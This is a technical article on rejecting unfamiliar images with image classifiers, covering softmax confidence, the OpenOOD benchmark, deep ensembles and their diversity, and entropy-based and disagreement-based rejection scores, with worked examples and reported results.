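# Deep ensembles and calibration for rejecting unfamiliar images

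## Unfamiliar images and the ways a classifier can reject them

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. The list comes from the training data, and the network cannot give an answer outside it. For example, CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small color photographs in ten classes, including airplanes, birds and trucks. A classifier trained on it will assign a photograph of an apple to one of those ten classes, sometimes with high confidence. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognizing such images so that the system can decline to classify them. The "distribution" is the source of the training data. An in-distribution, or familiar, image comes from that source and shows one of the training classes. An out-of-distribution, or unfamiliar, image shows something that belongs to none of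 those classes.

A confident wrong answer does harm by giving people false assurance. In the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) point out that people may not question a wrong answer given at 95% confidence, while a report of high uncertainty lets a person step in before anyone acts on the answer.

### From an image to a forced answer

For an image $x$ and $K$ classes, the network computes $K$ raw scores $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$, known as logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

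$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

The probabilities of the known classes sum to one, which leaves no probability for "none of these". The classifier picks the class with the highest probability, so it assigns every image, however unfamiliar, to a known class.

When an image is unfamiliar, a network rarely spreads its probability evenly, such as 10% to each of ten classes, though doing so would signal its uncertainty. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) attribute this to the exponential in the softmax function, which grows so fast that a small lead in the logits becomes a large lead in probability. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the top digit received a probability of 91% on average.

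Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so an image with logits (9, 4, 3) and one with logits (6, 1, 0) both get a probability of 99.1% for the first class, even though the first image's logits are much larger.

### The reject rule

The remedy is to compute one more number, a score $S(x)$ for how unfamiliar the image looks, and to compare it with a threshold $\lambda$:

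$$G(x) = \begin{cases} \text{reject} & \text{if } S(x) \ge \lambda \\ \text{answer} & \text{if } S(x) < \lambda \end{cases}$$

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) use this form in *OpenOOD v1.5* for the field's standard benchmark. The classifier answers as usual unless the score is at or above the threshold, in which case the system hands the image over, for example to a person. Many papers flip the sign so that familiar images score high, and the system then rejects images that score below the threshold.

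The threshold $\lambda$ can be set without any unfamiliar images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual method, which is to choose the value at which the system accepts a high share of familiar images, for instance 95%. At that setting, it wrongly rejects about one familiar image in twenty. How many unfamiliar images it accepts depends on the score.

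### What counts as unfamiliar

For the CIFAR-10 classifier, an ordinary test photograph of a dog is a familiar image. A bottle from CIFAR-100, a sister collection with a hundred other classes, is near-OOD because the class is new but the picture is a similar small object photograph from the same original pool. A house number is far-OOD because both its subject and its look differ plainly from the training data. A blurry photograph of a dog is an example of covariate shift, since the classifier was trained on dogs and only the picture quality has changed.

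*COOkeD* (2025), a paper on combining classifiers, takes the usual view that images of known classes count as familiar even when their lighting, style or quality is unusual, because the classifier should be able to label them. On this view, a detector should accept a blurry photo of a dog if dogs are a known class. By contrast, the model cannot correctly label an image from a new class, as *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) points out.

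### Scoring a finished network

Most detectors are post-hoc, meaning that they compute $S(x)$ from a trained classifier without retraining it. The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, $\text{MSP}(x) = \max_k p_k(x)$, a baseline proposed by Hendrycks and Gimpel that is still in use; low values suggest an unfamiliar image. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed the energy score, $E(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{f_k(x)}$, where high values suggest an unfamiliar image. Energy keeps the absolute size of the logits, which softmax discards. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of plant-disease classifiers, also stresses this difference. The two sets of logits above have the same MSP but energies of −9.01 and −6.01. The two scores are related by $\log \text{MSP}(x) = E(x) + \max_k f_k(x)$. On familiar images the energy tends to be low and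 the top logit high, so these terms partly cancel in MSP. Liu and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 photograph and a house number for which a network gave MSPs of 1.00 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. Other scores use the network's internal features. Sun and colleagues, for example, measure the distance from the image's feature vector, scaled to length one, to its $k$-th nearest neighbor among the training images.

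A classifier learns to tell dogs from trucks, but its training doesn't require it to tell dogs and trucks from everything else. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues that because of this mismatch, rejecting unfamiliar images by a classifier's score leaves errors that no better score can remove. The objection also applies to any alternative that still relies on supervised classifiers.

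### Changing what there is to score

A post-hoc detector takes the network as it comes. The alternatives change the network, the number of networks or the probabilities that come out.

- Train several networks from different random starts and average their predicted probabilities. This is a deep ensemble. It offers a signal that no single network has, the disagreement among its members, and it multiplies the cost of training and of use by the number of members.
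- Calibrate the confidence, so that of all the predictions at 80% confidence about 80% are right. Expected calibration error measures the remaining gap, and the usual repair, temperature scaling, divides all logits by a single number.
- Build one network differently, so that its output reflects how far an image lies from the training data. One pass through one network then has to do the work of an ensemble.
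- Keep the architecture and change the training: a different loss, mixed or distorted training pictures, or outside images on which the network learns to be unsure.

Gillis and Trappenberg insist on separating the method that produces the predictions from the measure that summarizes them. This matters for any comparison, because the two can be combined. A builder can compute the MSP of an ensemble's averaged prediction, as with any other prediction, and can still measure distances in the features of a network trained in an unusual way. So a builder often doesn't need to choose between an ensemble and a post-hoc score.

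### AUROC and FPR@95

Comparing scores requires a measure that does not depend on the choice of threshold, usually AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the rate of correct detections against the rate of false alarms as the threshold varies. The area under it is the probability that a random familiar image is scored as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

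Suppose three familiar images have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two unfamiliar ones have 0.7 and 0.3. There are six ways to pair a familiar image with an unfamiliar one, and the familiar image has the higher confidence in five of them. The exception is the pair with the familiar image at 0.6 and the unfamiliar one at 0.7, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 83%.

AUROC depends only on how the scores are ordered, so Hendrycks and Gimpel could call softmax probabilities misleading as statements of confidence and still recommend them for detection. On the random noise that drew 91% confidence, MSP reached an AUROC of 90% because real digits mostly scored higher. Hendrycks and Gimpel also warn that AUROC is a poor guide when one group is far larger than the other, which may well be the case when a classifier is in use.

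FPR@95 is the false positive rate at the single threshold where the true positive rate is 95%. Papers differ on which images count as positive. In *OpenOOD*, the benchmark's first version, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) count familiar images as positive, as do Liu and colleagues. Their figure is the share of unfamiliar images that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar ones. Zhang and colleagues count unfamiliar images as positive in version 1.5, so their figure is the share of familiar images that the detector rejects when it rejects 95% of unfamiliar ones.

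The two versions give different results for the same detector on the five images above. With so few images, "95%" has to mean all of them. Version 1 has to accept every familiar image, so it accepts everything from 0.6 upward, which admits one of the two unfamiliar images, or 50%. Version 1.5 has to reject both unfamiliar images, so it rejects everything up to 0.7, including one of the three familiar images, or 33%. Setting the version 1.5 threshold also requires unfamiliar images, whereas version 1 needs only familiar ones and is therefore closer to what a builder can do. AUROC is the same in both versions.

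FPR@95 and AUROC can also give different impressions of the same experiment. When Liu and colleagues replaced MSP with energy on a CIFAR-10 network, the average FPR@95 over six unfamiliar data sets fell from 51.0% to 33.0%, a large drop, but the average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%. On one of the six, a set of texture photographs, FPR@95 improved while AUROC got worse, falling from 88.5% to 85.2%. Measuring how well a system rejects its own mistakes on familiar images requires other measures, such as risk–coverage curves.

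### The OpenOOD benchmark

For years researchers chose their own unfamiliar data sets, and Yang and colleagues complain that some reported only those on which their method did well. Their benchmark compared 35 methods on common tests. For OOD detection it used four familiar data sets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet (a thousand classes of ordinary photographs) and the handwritten digits of MNIST. They also cleaned the unfamiliar sets, for example by removing 1,207 Tiny ImageNet pictures that showed CIFAR-10 classes. The main weakness, which they acknowledge, is that they ran each method only once.

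Version 1.5 covers about 40 methods. It drops MNIST as a familiar set and adds ImageNet-200, a subset of 200 ImageNet classes that needs less computation. On the two CIFAR sets and ImageNet-200, Zhang and colleagues trained an 18-layer network, ResNet-18, three times for each method. For the full ImageNet-1K, they mostly scored ready-made networks, mainly the 50-layer ResNet-50. They also fixed a serious fault in version 1, where some outside images used for training shared classes with the unfamiliar test images, which turned part of the detection task into ordinary classification. Version 1.5 keeps these classes apart and tunes each method's settings on separate validation images.

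The table gives the splits, with the AUROC in percent that Zhang and colleagues report for the two simplest scores.

| Familiar data | Near-OOD sets | Far-OOD sets | MSP, near / far | Energy, near / far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 88.0 / 90.7 | 87.6 / 91.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 80.3 / 77.8 | 80.9 / 79.8 |
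| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | 83.3 / 90.1 | 82.5 / 90.9 |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | 76.0 / 85.2 | 75.9 / 89.5 |

SVHN contains images of house numbers and Places365 images of scenes. SSB-hard has 49,000 images from 980 classes of a larger version of ImageNet, while NINCO has 5,879 hand-picked images.

Energy beats MSP on far-OOD images in every row, though on CIFAR-10 the gap is within the spread between training runs. It does worse than MSP on near-OOD images in three of the four rows. So the gain that Liu and colleagues found on mostly far-OOD data sets does not carry over to the harder near-OOD images. Zhang and colleagues conclude more broadly from the full results that no method is best throughout.

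For CIFAR, the labels "near" and "far" depend on what the images show, and with CIFAR-100 as the familiar set, both scores do worse on the far images. Zhang and colleagues found ImageNet's thousand classes too varied for that approach, so they sorted the sets by how difficult each was for detectors. Near-OOD is therefore harder on ImageNet partly by definition. iNaturalist and OpenImage-O also moved from near in version 1 to far in version 1.5, so near-OOD figures for ImageNet are not comparable between the two versions.

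Version 1.5 also has a "full-spectrum" setting, which counts corrupted, restyled and newly collected pictures of the known classes, such as the blurry dog, as familiar. On ImageNet-1K, this lowers the near-OOD AUROC of MSP from 76.0% to 60.8%, and most other methods also do worse. Apparently the detectors react to a change of style much as they react to a new class.

*A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç, 2026) still uses the benchmark to compare four ways of training one architecture. But the benchmark is becoming outdated. *ICONIC-444* (2026), which introduces a large industrial data set, argues that networks with broad pretraining may already have seen images similar to the "unfamiliar" ones, which would inflate their scores.

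The ImageNet labels are also a problem. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, examined ImageNet validation images that an earlier relabeling effort could not match to any class, and found 655 that belong to none of the thousand classes. One is a Denison barb, a small fish, labeled "electric ray". OpenOOD draws its familiar ImageNet test images from the same 50,000 validation images. Roughly one in 76 of these source images is therefore unfamiliar, and a detector that correctly rejects one is penalized.

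The 655 images are a very hard test set. With familiar images as the positive group, the best of 21 post-hoc detectors on a strong recent network wrongly accepted 16.9% of NINCO, 33.1% of SSB-hard and 65.0% of the new set. The best overall result on the new set came from a model that matches images to text, which was also given a list of lookalike class names to compare against. It wrongly accepted about 51%. People had already mistaken all of these images for a known class, so the set is closer to a worst case than to what a classifier would see in everyday use. Rozumnyi and colleagues did not test ensembles on it.

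## Training a deep ensemble

Training a deep ensemble requires few additions to an ordinary training script. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) gave the procedure that practitioners still follow. They wanted an alternative to Bayesian neural networks, which put a probability distribution over the weights and are harder to implement and slower to train.

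### Proper scoring rules

The loss should be a proper scoring rule. A scoring rule $S(p, k)$ gives a number to the stated probabilities $p$ once the true label $k$ is known, with higher numbers for better predictions. Suppose that, for images like this one, the labels really occur with frequencies $q$. The expected score is then $S(p,q) = \sum_k q_k S(p,k)$, and the rule is proper if

$$S(p,q) \le S(q,q) \quad \text{with equality only when } p = q.$$

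The best expected score therefore goes to the true frequencies and to nothing else.

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, qualifies. Its score is $\log p_k$, and the shortfall from stating $p$ instead of $q$ is

$$S(q,q) - S(p,q) = \sum_k q_k \log \frac{q_k}{p_k},$$

the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when $p = q$. The Brier score also qualifies. It is the squared distance between the stated probabilities and a vector with a one for the true label and zeros elsewhere. Its expected value is $\sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2 + \sum_k q_k(1-q_k)$, and only the first sum depends on $p$.

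If 70% of a set of blurry photographs show dogs and 30% show cats, a network that gives "dog" 70% has an expected cross-entropy of 0.61, while one that gives it 95% has 0.93 (lower is better). An improper rule would reward the network with the probability it assigned to the true label. Predicting "dog" with 100% confidence would then score 0.70 on average and the correct 70% only 0.58, so training would push the network toward overconfidence.

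Most classifiers already train on cross-entropy, so this step usually changes nothing. It also doesn't directly help with unfamiliar images, because the expected loss is taken over the training distribution.

### The recipe

1. Choose an architecture and a number of members $M$. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend five.
2. Draw the initial weights of each network separately at random.
3. Train each network on the full training set, shuffled in its own order. The networks don't interact, so they can train in parallel.
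4. If desired, add adversarial examples to the training.
5. At use, run the image through every network and average the probabilities: $\bar p_k(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_k^{(m)}(x)$.

The averaged prediction can have low confidence even when every member is confident, if the members predict different classes. Suppose three members give an unfamiliar image the probabilities (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) and (0.10, 0.10, 0.80). Each has a top probability of at least 80%, but the average is (0.35, 0.35, 0.30). If all three had given the same class 90%, the average for that class would also be 90%.

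An older way to make members differ is bagging, which trains each one on a random sample drawn with replacement from the training set. With $N$ images and $N$ draws, a given image enters the sample with probability $1-(1-1/N)^N$, which approaches $1 - 1/e$, or 63%. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, each network would learn from about 31,600 distinct ones. Losing the rest is reasonable for a learner that always reaches the same solution from the same data. Neural networks reach different solutions even from the same data, and they do better with more data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their ensembles worse.

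The adversarial step shifts each training image in the direction that most raises the loss, $x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell)$, with $\epsilon$ at 1% of the input range, and trains the network on both versions. This helped on handwritten digits at every ensemble size. On house numbers it helped a single network, but the benefit shrank as the ensemble grew. Later work mostly omits this step.

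### The original tests on unknown classes

In the first test, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained small networks on the digits of MNIST and tested them on NotMNIST, which contains images of letters in the same format. They measured the entropy of the averaged prediction, which is high when the probability is spread over many classes. Entropy was low for digits. For letters, it rose as networks were added to the ensemble, much faster than with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network several times with random units switched off. Dropout still classified some letters with nearly full confidence. The ensemble's members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1.

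They repeated the test with house numbers (SVHN) as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data, with a similar result. For ImageNet, they trained on the dog classes and tested on all the others. Uncertainty on the unknown classes again improved with more ensemble members, but they lacked the computing resources to test a rival method there. Finally, they mixed digits and letters, kept only the predictions above a confidence threshold, and measured how many were right. Dropout had low accuracy even at high thresholds, while the ensemble was far more accurate.

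These results are histograms and curves, without an AUROC, so they show the direction of the effect but not its size. Dereka, Karpukhin and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying Deep Ensembles*, trained ensembles of five ResNet-18 networks using the OpenOOD benchmark's procedure and scored each image by the highest class probability after averaging across the networks. The ensembles reached an AUROC of 91.07 on near-OOD and 93.55 on far-OOD images for CIFAR-10, and 82.55 and 80.61 for CIFAR-100. These values are two to three points above the MSP of a single network in OpenOOD v1.5.

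### Why separate starts lead to different errors

Training moves a network's weights downhill on a surface whose height is the loss. This surface has many low regions, and the random starting weights determine which one the network reaches. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, tested whether networks in different regions behave differently. They measured the share of test images, mainly from CIFAR-10, on which two networks chose different classes. They compared predictions rather than weights because reordering a network's hidden units changes its weights but not its function.

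Fort and colleagues found that checkpoints saved along one training run made mostly the same predictions, while networks trained from different starting weights differed far more in their predictions, at similar accuracy. They also made variants of a trained network by stepping in random directions in weight space, by dropout, and by sampling from a Gaussian fitted to its last training steps. The variants could predict much like the original even when their weights were some distance from the original's. Fort and colleagues also traced curved paths between two separately trained networks. Accuracy hardly changed along these paths but the predictions changed, so two networks with the same loss can be quite different classifiers.

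The difference carries over to unfamiliar images. Fort and colleagues measured the disagreement among five CIFAR-10 networks of each kind on images of house numbers, with zero meaning identical probabilities. Disagreement was 0.384 for networks trained from separate starts, 0.153 for checkpoints from one run, and 0.087 and 0.034 for the two Gaussian methods. A small move in weight space probably leaves most of the learned features in place, so if one network confidently classifies a house number as a truck, its neighbors do too, and averaging their predictions doesn't reduce the false confidence.

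Even networks trained from different starting weights make partly related errors. If two ten-class networks were each right 90% of the time and their errors were unrelated, they would choose different classes on about 19% of test images. In experiments by Fort and colleagues, separately trained networks disagreed less often than they would have with unrelated errors.

### Size, seeds, architecture and cost

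The gain from each added member shrinks quickly. On ImageNet, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measured an error of 22.2% for one network, 20.5% for two, 19.1% for five and 18.7% for ten. Two networks therefore give about half of the improvement that ten give, and five give almost nine tenths. Gillis and Trappenberg describe five members as the common choice, with diminishing returns beyond that, and Ovadia and colleagues found that five give most of the gain.

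A random seed usually controls both the initial weights and the order of the data. Fort and colleagues varied them separately and found that both add variety, with the initial weights mattering more. Data order counted for more at high learning rates. With both held fixed, runs on Google's TPU chips produced exactly the same function every time, so a forgotten seed setting can yield five copies of one network. (On graphics processors, small numerical differences kept the runs from being identical.)

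The members of a deep ensemble normally share one architecture, mostly for convenience. Members with different architectures can also be averaged, but weighting their predictions equally makes sense only if the members are of similar quality.

The compute needed to train a deep ensemble grows almost in proportion to the number of networks. Suteu and Şerban (2026) measured this for ensembles of four on CIFAR-100 in *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation*, using one A100 graphics processor. Their vision transformer, ViT-B/16, started from pretrained weights.

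| Network | Members | Training (hours) | Storage (MB) | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1 | 0.60 | 95 | 12,622 |
| ResNet-50 | 4 | 2.42 | 379 | 3,156 |
| ViT-B/16 | 1 | 0.64 | 344 | 3,371 |
| ViT-B/16 | 4 | 2.57 | 1,374 | 843 |

Training memory doesn't grow with the number of members if they train one after another. At inference, running the members in parallel on separate processors keeps the delay per image near that of one network, but doesn't reduce the total computation. For most systems, inference is a greater burden than training because its computation recurs with every image.

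### Pushing members apart during training

Training an ensemble's members to disagree can make the ensemble worse. The loss of the averaged prediction equals the members' average loss minus a diversity term called the Jensen gap. Say two members give the true class 90% and 50%. Their average cross-entropy is 0.399, and the averaged prediction of 70% has a loss of 0.357, so the gap is about 0.04. Forcing members apart widens the gap, but the ensemble improves only if the members' average loss rises by less than the gap does. Suteu and Şerban cite work by Abe and colleagues in which forcing the outputs of large networks apart harmed performance.

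Dereka and colleagues' saliency-diversified deep ensembles (SDDE) encourage members to use different image regions, rather than diversifying their outputs directly. For each member and training image, the method computes a saliency map, which marks the regions that most raise the score of the true class. The loss is the members' average cross-entropy plus a small multiple of the average cosine similarity between their maps. One member might then rely on a dog's ears and another on its legs. Because the similarity term compares the members' maps, the members have to train jointly.

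On CIFAR-10 this gave a near/far AUROC of 92.06/94.60, against 91.07/93.55 for the plain ensemble. But the comparison changed two things at once. The plain ensemble was scored by its top averaged probability and SDDE by its top averaged logit. Dereka and colleagues also ran both with the logit score, and most of the advantage disappeared:

| Familiar data | Gain of SDDE with different scores, near / far | Gain with the same logit score, near / far |
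|---|---|---|
| MNIST | +4.11 / +1.54 | +2.79 / +0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | +0.99 / +1.05 | +0.24 / +0.19 |
| CIFAR-100 | +1.10 / +1.78 | +0.33 / +0.36 |
| ImageNet-1K | +0.24 / +3.26 | +0.05 / +0.18 |

Results on CIFAR-10 varied by 0.1 to 0.2 points between repeated trainings, about as much as the remaining gain there. So outside MNIST, someone with a plain ensemble gets most of the benefit by changing the score, without retraining.

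Losses that act on the outputs had mixed results in the same tests. One of them, adaptive diversity promoting, spreads out the probabilities the members assign to wrong classes. On ImageNet it raised the members' average error from 25.4% to 34.6% and left the ensemble's error unchanged at about 25%. With the logit score, it also did worse than the plain ensemble on both CIFAR-10 tests.

Tiulpin and Blaschko (2021), in *Greedy Bayesian Posterior Approximation with Deep Ensembles*, report much larger gains. They train the members one at a time. Each new network $z_k$ minimizes its ordinary loss plus

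$$\log \sum_{j<k} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lambda}{M}\, \mathbb{E}_{x^*}\, \lVert z_k(x^*) - z_j(x^*) \rVert^2\right),$$

which is large when its outputs lie close to those of an earlier member. The inputs $x^*$ are random noise, drawn with five times the variance of the training data. The members therefore have to fit the same labels on real images and are rewarded for differing elsewhere.

With 11 members and their disagreement as the score, Tiulpin and Blaschko's method raised the average AUROC over ten unfamiliar data sets by one to three points on CIFAR-10 and by four to nine on CIFAR-100. For one architecture on CIFAR-100, the average rose from 79% to 88%. However, four of the ten data sets consist of synthetic patterns such as Gaussian noise, which resemble the inputs on which the method trains its members to disagree, so the average probably overstates the gain on photographs of new classes.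 Training took 70–90% longer than training the members of a plain ensemble one after another, and the members cannot be trained in parallel. Using the trained ensemble takes the same amount of computation. Tiulpin and Blaschko did not compare their method with other ways of diversifying an ensemble.

### Ensembles of pretrained networks

Much of the evidence so far comes from networks trained from scratch. Practitioners now more often download a network trained on a large image collection and fine-tune it on their own classes. If all ensemble members start from the same downloaded network, they lose their main source of variety, and only the starting weights of the new final layer and the order of the training data differ randomly.

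Zhou, Shelhamer and Pleiss (2025), in *Asymmetric Duos*, argue that members fine-tuned from the same pretrained network tend to settle in the same low-loss region and that ensembling them helps much less. One sign of this is that averaging the weights of several fine-tuned networks often yields a good network. Averaging would not work for networks trained from separate starts, because the loss is high midway along the straight line between their weights.

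The measured loss of benefit is real but moderate. Suteu and Şerban fine-tuned four ViT-B/16 networks from one checkpoint:

| Familiar data | One network, near / far AUROC | Four networks, near / far AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 92.75 / 80.32 | 93.13 / 81.60 |
| ImageNet-1K | 79.04 / 88.07 | 80.24 / 90.22 |

On CIFAR-100, the near-OOD gain is only 0.4 points, and the far-OOD gain is no larger than the spread between runs. The ImageNet gains of 1.2 and 2.2 points are more reliable. For comparison, convolutional networks trained from scratch on the CIFAR sets gain 1.4 to 2.9 points in their tables, with house numbers as the unfamiliar images.

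The choice of starting network matters more than the number of ensemble members. A single fine-tuned transformer scores 92.75% on near-OOD images for CIFAR-100, ten points above Dereka and colleagues' ensemble of five ResNet-18 networks. Some of that lead may come from pretraining on images that resemble the "unfamiliar" ones, a problem that *ICONIC-444* raises.

The members of Dereka and colleagues' ImageNet ensembles also seem to have started from one trained network, because the ResNet-50 training lasted only 30 epochs at a low learning rate. The members' errors had a correlation of 94%, compared with 59% on CIFAR-10, and using five members lowered the error by just 0.6 points. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had gained three points with five separately trained networks. Results for "deep ensembles" on ImageNet can therefore describe either networks that share a trained starting point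 or networks trained separately. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) uses pretrained DINO transformers, and its baseline of four members with different random seeds also provides little evidence about networks with separate pretraining.

Sharing more of the network makes the members even more alike. At the extreme, the pretrained part stays frozen and each member is only a new final layer. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) explains that such layers drift toward similar decisions because they receive the same features, labels and loss. Explicitly encouraging diversity therefore has a clearer purpose here than in a full ensemble. Klein (2025), in *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, describes training final layers with a loss term that drives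 their outputs apart.

Suteu and Şerban give a related explanation for their own method, whose members share all the main weights and differ in how strongly they use each feature. The members can disagree about a feature's importance, but none can extract a feature that the others lack. On ImageNet the method reached a near-OOD AUROC of 77.95%, below the 79.04% of a single network. An ensemble using randomly initialized adapters, which are small trainable additions to a frozen transformer, reached 80.93/91.84 and beat the four fully fine-tuned networks. Suteu and Şerban attribute the difference to how far each method moves its members from the shared checkpoint.

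The more direct remedy is to combine separately pretrained networks. Zhou and colleagues pair a large network with a much smaller one of another architecture, for example a ConvNeXt with 89 million parameters and a network with 9 million. They add the two networks' logits, each multiplied by a weight fitted on held-out familiar images. If the small network is useless, its weight can go to zero. Very uneven pairs did worse than the large network alone when the weights were equal. Fitting the weights improved accuracy and the separation of right from wrong predictions, and the small network added 10–20% more computation, compared with 100% for a second large network. However, their out-of-distribution tests use new pictures of known classes, so it is still unclear how much such a pair helps in rejecting images of new classes.

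## Turning an ensemble's outputs into a rejection score

An ensemble of $M$ networks produces $M$ sets of probabilities for every image, but the reject rule uses a single number. A builder can average the probabilities and score the result, or score each member's probabilities and average the scores. The difference between these two scores measures how much the members disagree, so it can also be used as a rejection score.

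Most of these scores use entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$. Entropy is zero when one class has probability 1 and reaches its maximum, $\log K$, when all $K$ classes are equally likely. Unlike MSP, it depends on the probability of every class. The predictions (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) have the same MSP, but their entropies are 0.69 and 1.04.

The main candidates are:

- the MSP of the averaged prediction, $\max_k \bar p_k(x)$, where low values suggest an unfamiliar image
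- ensemble entropy, $H(\bar p)$, the entropy of the averaged prediction
- average entropy, $\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p^{(m)})$, which measures how unsure the members are individually
- mutual information, which is ensemble entropy minus average entropy and measures disagreement
- a post-hoc score computed for each member and then averaged, such as energy: $\frac{1}{M}\sum_m E^{(m)}(x)$

### How ensemble entropy splits into two parts

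Mutual information is also the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the members' predictions from the ensemble's:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sum_k p^{(m)}_k \log \frac{p^{(m)}_k}{\bar p_k} = -\sum_k \bar p_k \log \bar p_k - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p^{(m)}).$$

The first term on the right follows because averaging $p^{(m)}_k$ over the members gives $\bar p_k$. That term is the ensemble entropy, so

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{ensemble entropy}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p^{(m)})}_{\text{average entropy}} + \underbrace{\text{MI}}_{\text{mutual information}}.$$

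Mutual information is therefore zero only when all members give the same probabilities.

Suppose three members classify three images into three classes. For an unclear image, every member gives (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). For a disputed image, each member puts 0.9 on a different class and 0.05 on each of the other two. For a clear image, every member gives (0.9, 0.05, 0.05).

| Score | Unclear | Disputed | Clear | Rejected first |
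|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP of the average | 0.400 | 0.333 | 0.900 | Disputed |
| Ensemble entropy | 1.089 | 1.099 | 0.394 | Disputed, barely |
| Average entropy | 1.089 | 0.394 | 0.394 | Unclear |
| Mutual information | 0 | 0.704 | 0 | Disputed |

Ensemble entropy is high for both the unclear image and the disputed one, so it hardly distinguishes between them. Average entropy is the same for the disputed image as for the clear one, so it cannot separate the two. Mutual information is zero for both the clear image and the unclear one, even though no member predicts any class for the unclear image with confidence.

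The table leaves out energy because the probabilities don't determine it. If each member's top logit is 2 for the unclear image and 8 for the disputed one, the averaged energies are −2.92 and −8.11, and the system rejects the unclear image first. If the top logit for the disputed image is 1 instead, its averaged energy is −1.11 and the system rejects it first.

### The case for disagreement

The argument for mutual information is that it measures disagreement among the ensemble's members, which can indicate an unfamiliar image. All members learn the same labels for the training images, so they should agree on similar images, but training doesn't require them to agree on images far from the training data. Fort and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks did disagree strongly on images of house numbers when they were trained from separate random initializations.

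Researchers often treat one part of the entropy, the average entropy, as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the image itself, such as a handwritten digit halfway between a 1 and a 7. They treat the other part, mutual information, as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of relevant training data. An unfamiliar image should cause epistemic uncertainty, so on this view a detector should use only mutual information.

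Ensemble entropy is less reliable as a rejection score when familiar images are ambiguous. *Logit Disagreement* (Raina, 2025) describes a training set in which half the images are ordinary digits and half are generated digits that people could read in more than one way. A network trained on it rightly gives uncertain predictions for many familiar images, so its entropy no longer separates digits from pictures of clothing.

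*Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) uses the mutual information of five networks as its main score for deciding which ultrasound images a radiologist should review. An image that all five networks rate as 50% likely to be malignant would score zero, the lowest possible value. Using this score alone would therefore be a problem if the radiologist should also see ambiguous cases.

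### A test on new classes

Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, examined whether disagreement between ensemble members identifies unfamiliar images. They trained five ResNet-50 networks from different seeds on 200 ImageNet classes and tested them on nine sets of unfamiliar images. The sets include ImageNet classes that resemble the training classes (Near-ImageNet-200), plants (iNaturalist), textures, tissue slides, colonoscopy frames and random noise. Another set, ImageNet-O, contains images that earlier researchers picked because a trained ResNet classified them confidently. The 200 training classes come from a benchmark by Kim and colleagues, not from OpenOOD, so the figures are not comparable with OpenOOD's.

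All values are percentages. Those for one network are averages over the five.

| Score | Networks | Mean AUROC, nine sets | Mean FPR@95, nine sets | AUROC, Near-ImageNet-200 | AUROC, iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 1 | 84.47 | 66.55 | 77.56 | 88.40 |
| Entropy | 1 | 85.98 | 62.12 | 78.18 | 89.64 |
| Energy | 1 | 88.56 | 47.71 | 75.96 | 90.78 |
| MSP of the average | 5 | 86.67 | 63.53 | 79.28 | 89.95 |
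| Ensemble entropy | 5 | 88.21 | 57.97 | 79.70 | 91.05 |
| Average entropy | 5 | 88.07 | 57.48 | 79.75 | 91.67 |
| Mutual information | 5 | 83.46 | 78.84 | 77.94 | 81.97 |
| Averaged energy | 5 | 90.16 | 43.38 | 77.60 | 92.43 |

Mutual information performed worst, behind even the MSP of a single network. On iNaturalist its FPR@95 was 90%, compared with 59% for the entropy of a single network. Average entropy, which doesn't measure disagreement between members, did as well as ensemble entropy. So the ensemble improved detection, but apparently not because its members disagreed more on unfamiliar images.

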